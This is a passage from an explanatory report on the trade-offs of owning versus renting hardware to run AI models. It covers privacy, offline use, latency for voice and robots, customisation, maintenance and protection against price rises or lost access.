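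Owning a machine doesn't by itself satisfy legal duties. In a survey of 1,411 developers in Mozilla's report, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models. Closed services often come with security audits, support for US health-privacy rules and an option to stop the provider keeping data. An organisation with its own server has to do that compliance work itself.

Privacy also limits routing, because sending a query to a larger hosted model means its contents leave the local machine. Confidential work may have to stay with the small model even when that model performs poorly.

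### Working offline

Working without a connection is the clearest case for having the hardware on site, because a rented GPU can't be reached offline. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model on their phone, with no signal. Dunnmon and colleagues add military and industrial sites, and ordinary cloud outages. An office worried only about brief outages could use a hosted model and keep a modest local one as a backup.

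### Response time and robots

For text, the network delay is usually small compared with the time a model takes to write an answer. Delay matters more in voice conversation. Goedecke expects that a small, fast model on the user's device may handle the talking and pass difficult questions to a larger one in a datacenter. The datacenter would still do almost all of the computation.

Robots have stricter limits on delay because the world keeps moving while they wait. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) explains that many robots use two layers of control. A few times a second, a planning layer interprets the scene and decides what to do. An action layer turns the plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. The action layer can't tolerate a wireless delay, so it has to run on the robot, but the planning layer can run elsewhere.

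Planning models can also be too demanding for a robot's own chip. NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter DreamZero needed two datacenter GPUs to update about seven times a second. One datacenter GPU draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, which would drain a humanoid robot's 2-kilowatt-hour battery in about an hour and a half even if the robot stood still.

Chiam and colleagues tested an optimised DreamZero on one B300 GPU, assuming a network delay of 10 milliseconds. Each calculation planned a robot's next 1.6 seconds of motion, so a new plan had to arrive within that time. When seven robots took turns using the GPU, 99% of plans arrived within 1.16 seconds and none came too late. Batching did not help, because DreamZero keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy even for one robot, but the seven robots still needed only one GPU. The team did not check whether the faster settings made the robots worse at their tasks.

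The assumed delay requires a GPU near the robots, though a factory could lease it. A datacenter farther away might also meet the 1.6-second limit over a steady connection. In either case, each robot needs enough computing power on board to stay safe if the network fails.

### Customisation

Some users want to retrain a model on their own data, or steer it by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. Goedecke thinks steering could be a decisive feature for some people. Retraining and steering both require access to the weights and control over the software. A rented dedicated GPU allows this just as well as an owned one. Renting is especially convenient for retraining, which may need several powerful chips for a few days.

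However, a customised model usually loses the benefit of pooling, because the host can't batch its requests with those of other customers. The exception is a customisation small enough for the host to store separately and apply on top of a shared model.

Control also brings extra work. In Mozilla's survey, 24% of developers cited maintenance as a challenge with open models and 23% cited deployment. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than weak models.

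### Protection from price rises and lost access

The owner of a machine avoids price rises and also doesn't depend on a provider having enough capacity. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi subscriptions three days after it presented Kimi K3 in July, because demand exceeded its capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights a week later so other companies could host the model.

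Most of this protection comes from the open weights, which let a customer switch hosts or run a downloaded copy on a rented GPU. Buying a computer doesn't provide this protection if the model is closed.

Owning the hardware matters when hosted and rented capacity become scarce or expensive at the same time, as could happen in a severe chip shortage. Goedecke also mentions that governments could ban AI datacenters, which would leave only local models available. An organisation that can't risk losing access could keep one machine running a smaller model for essential work and use a shared service for everything else.
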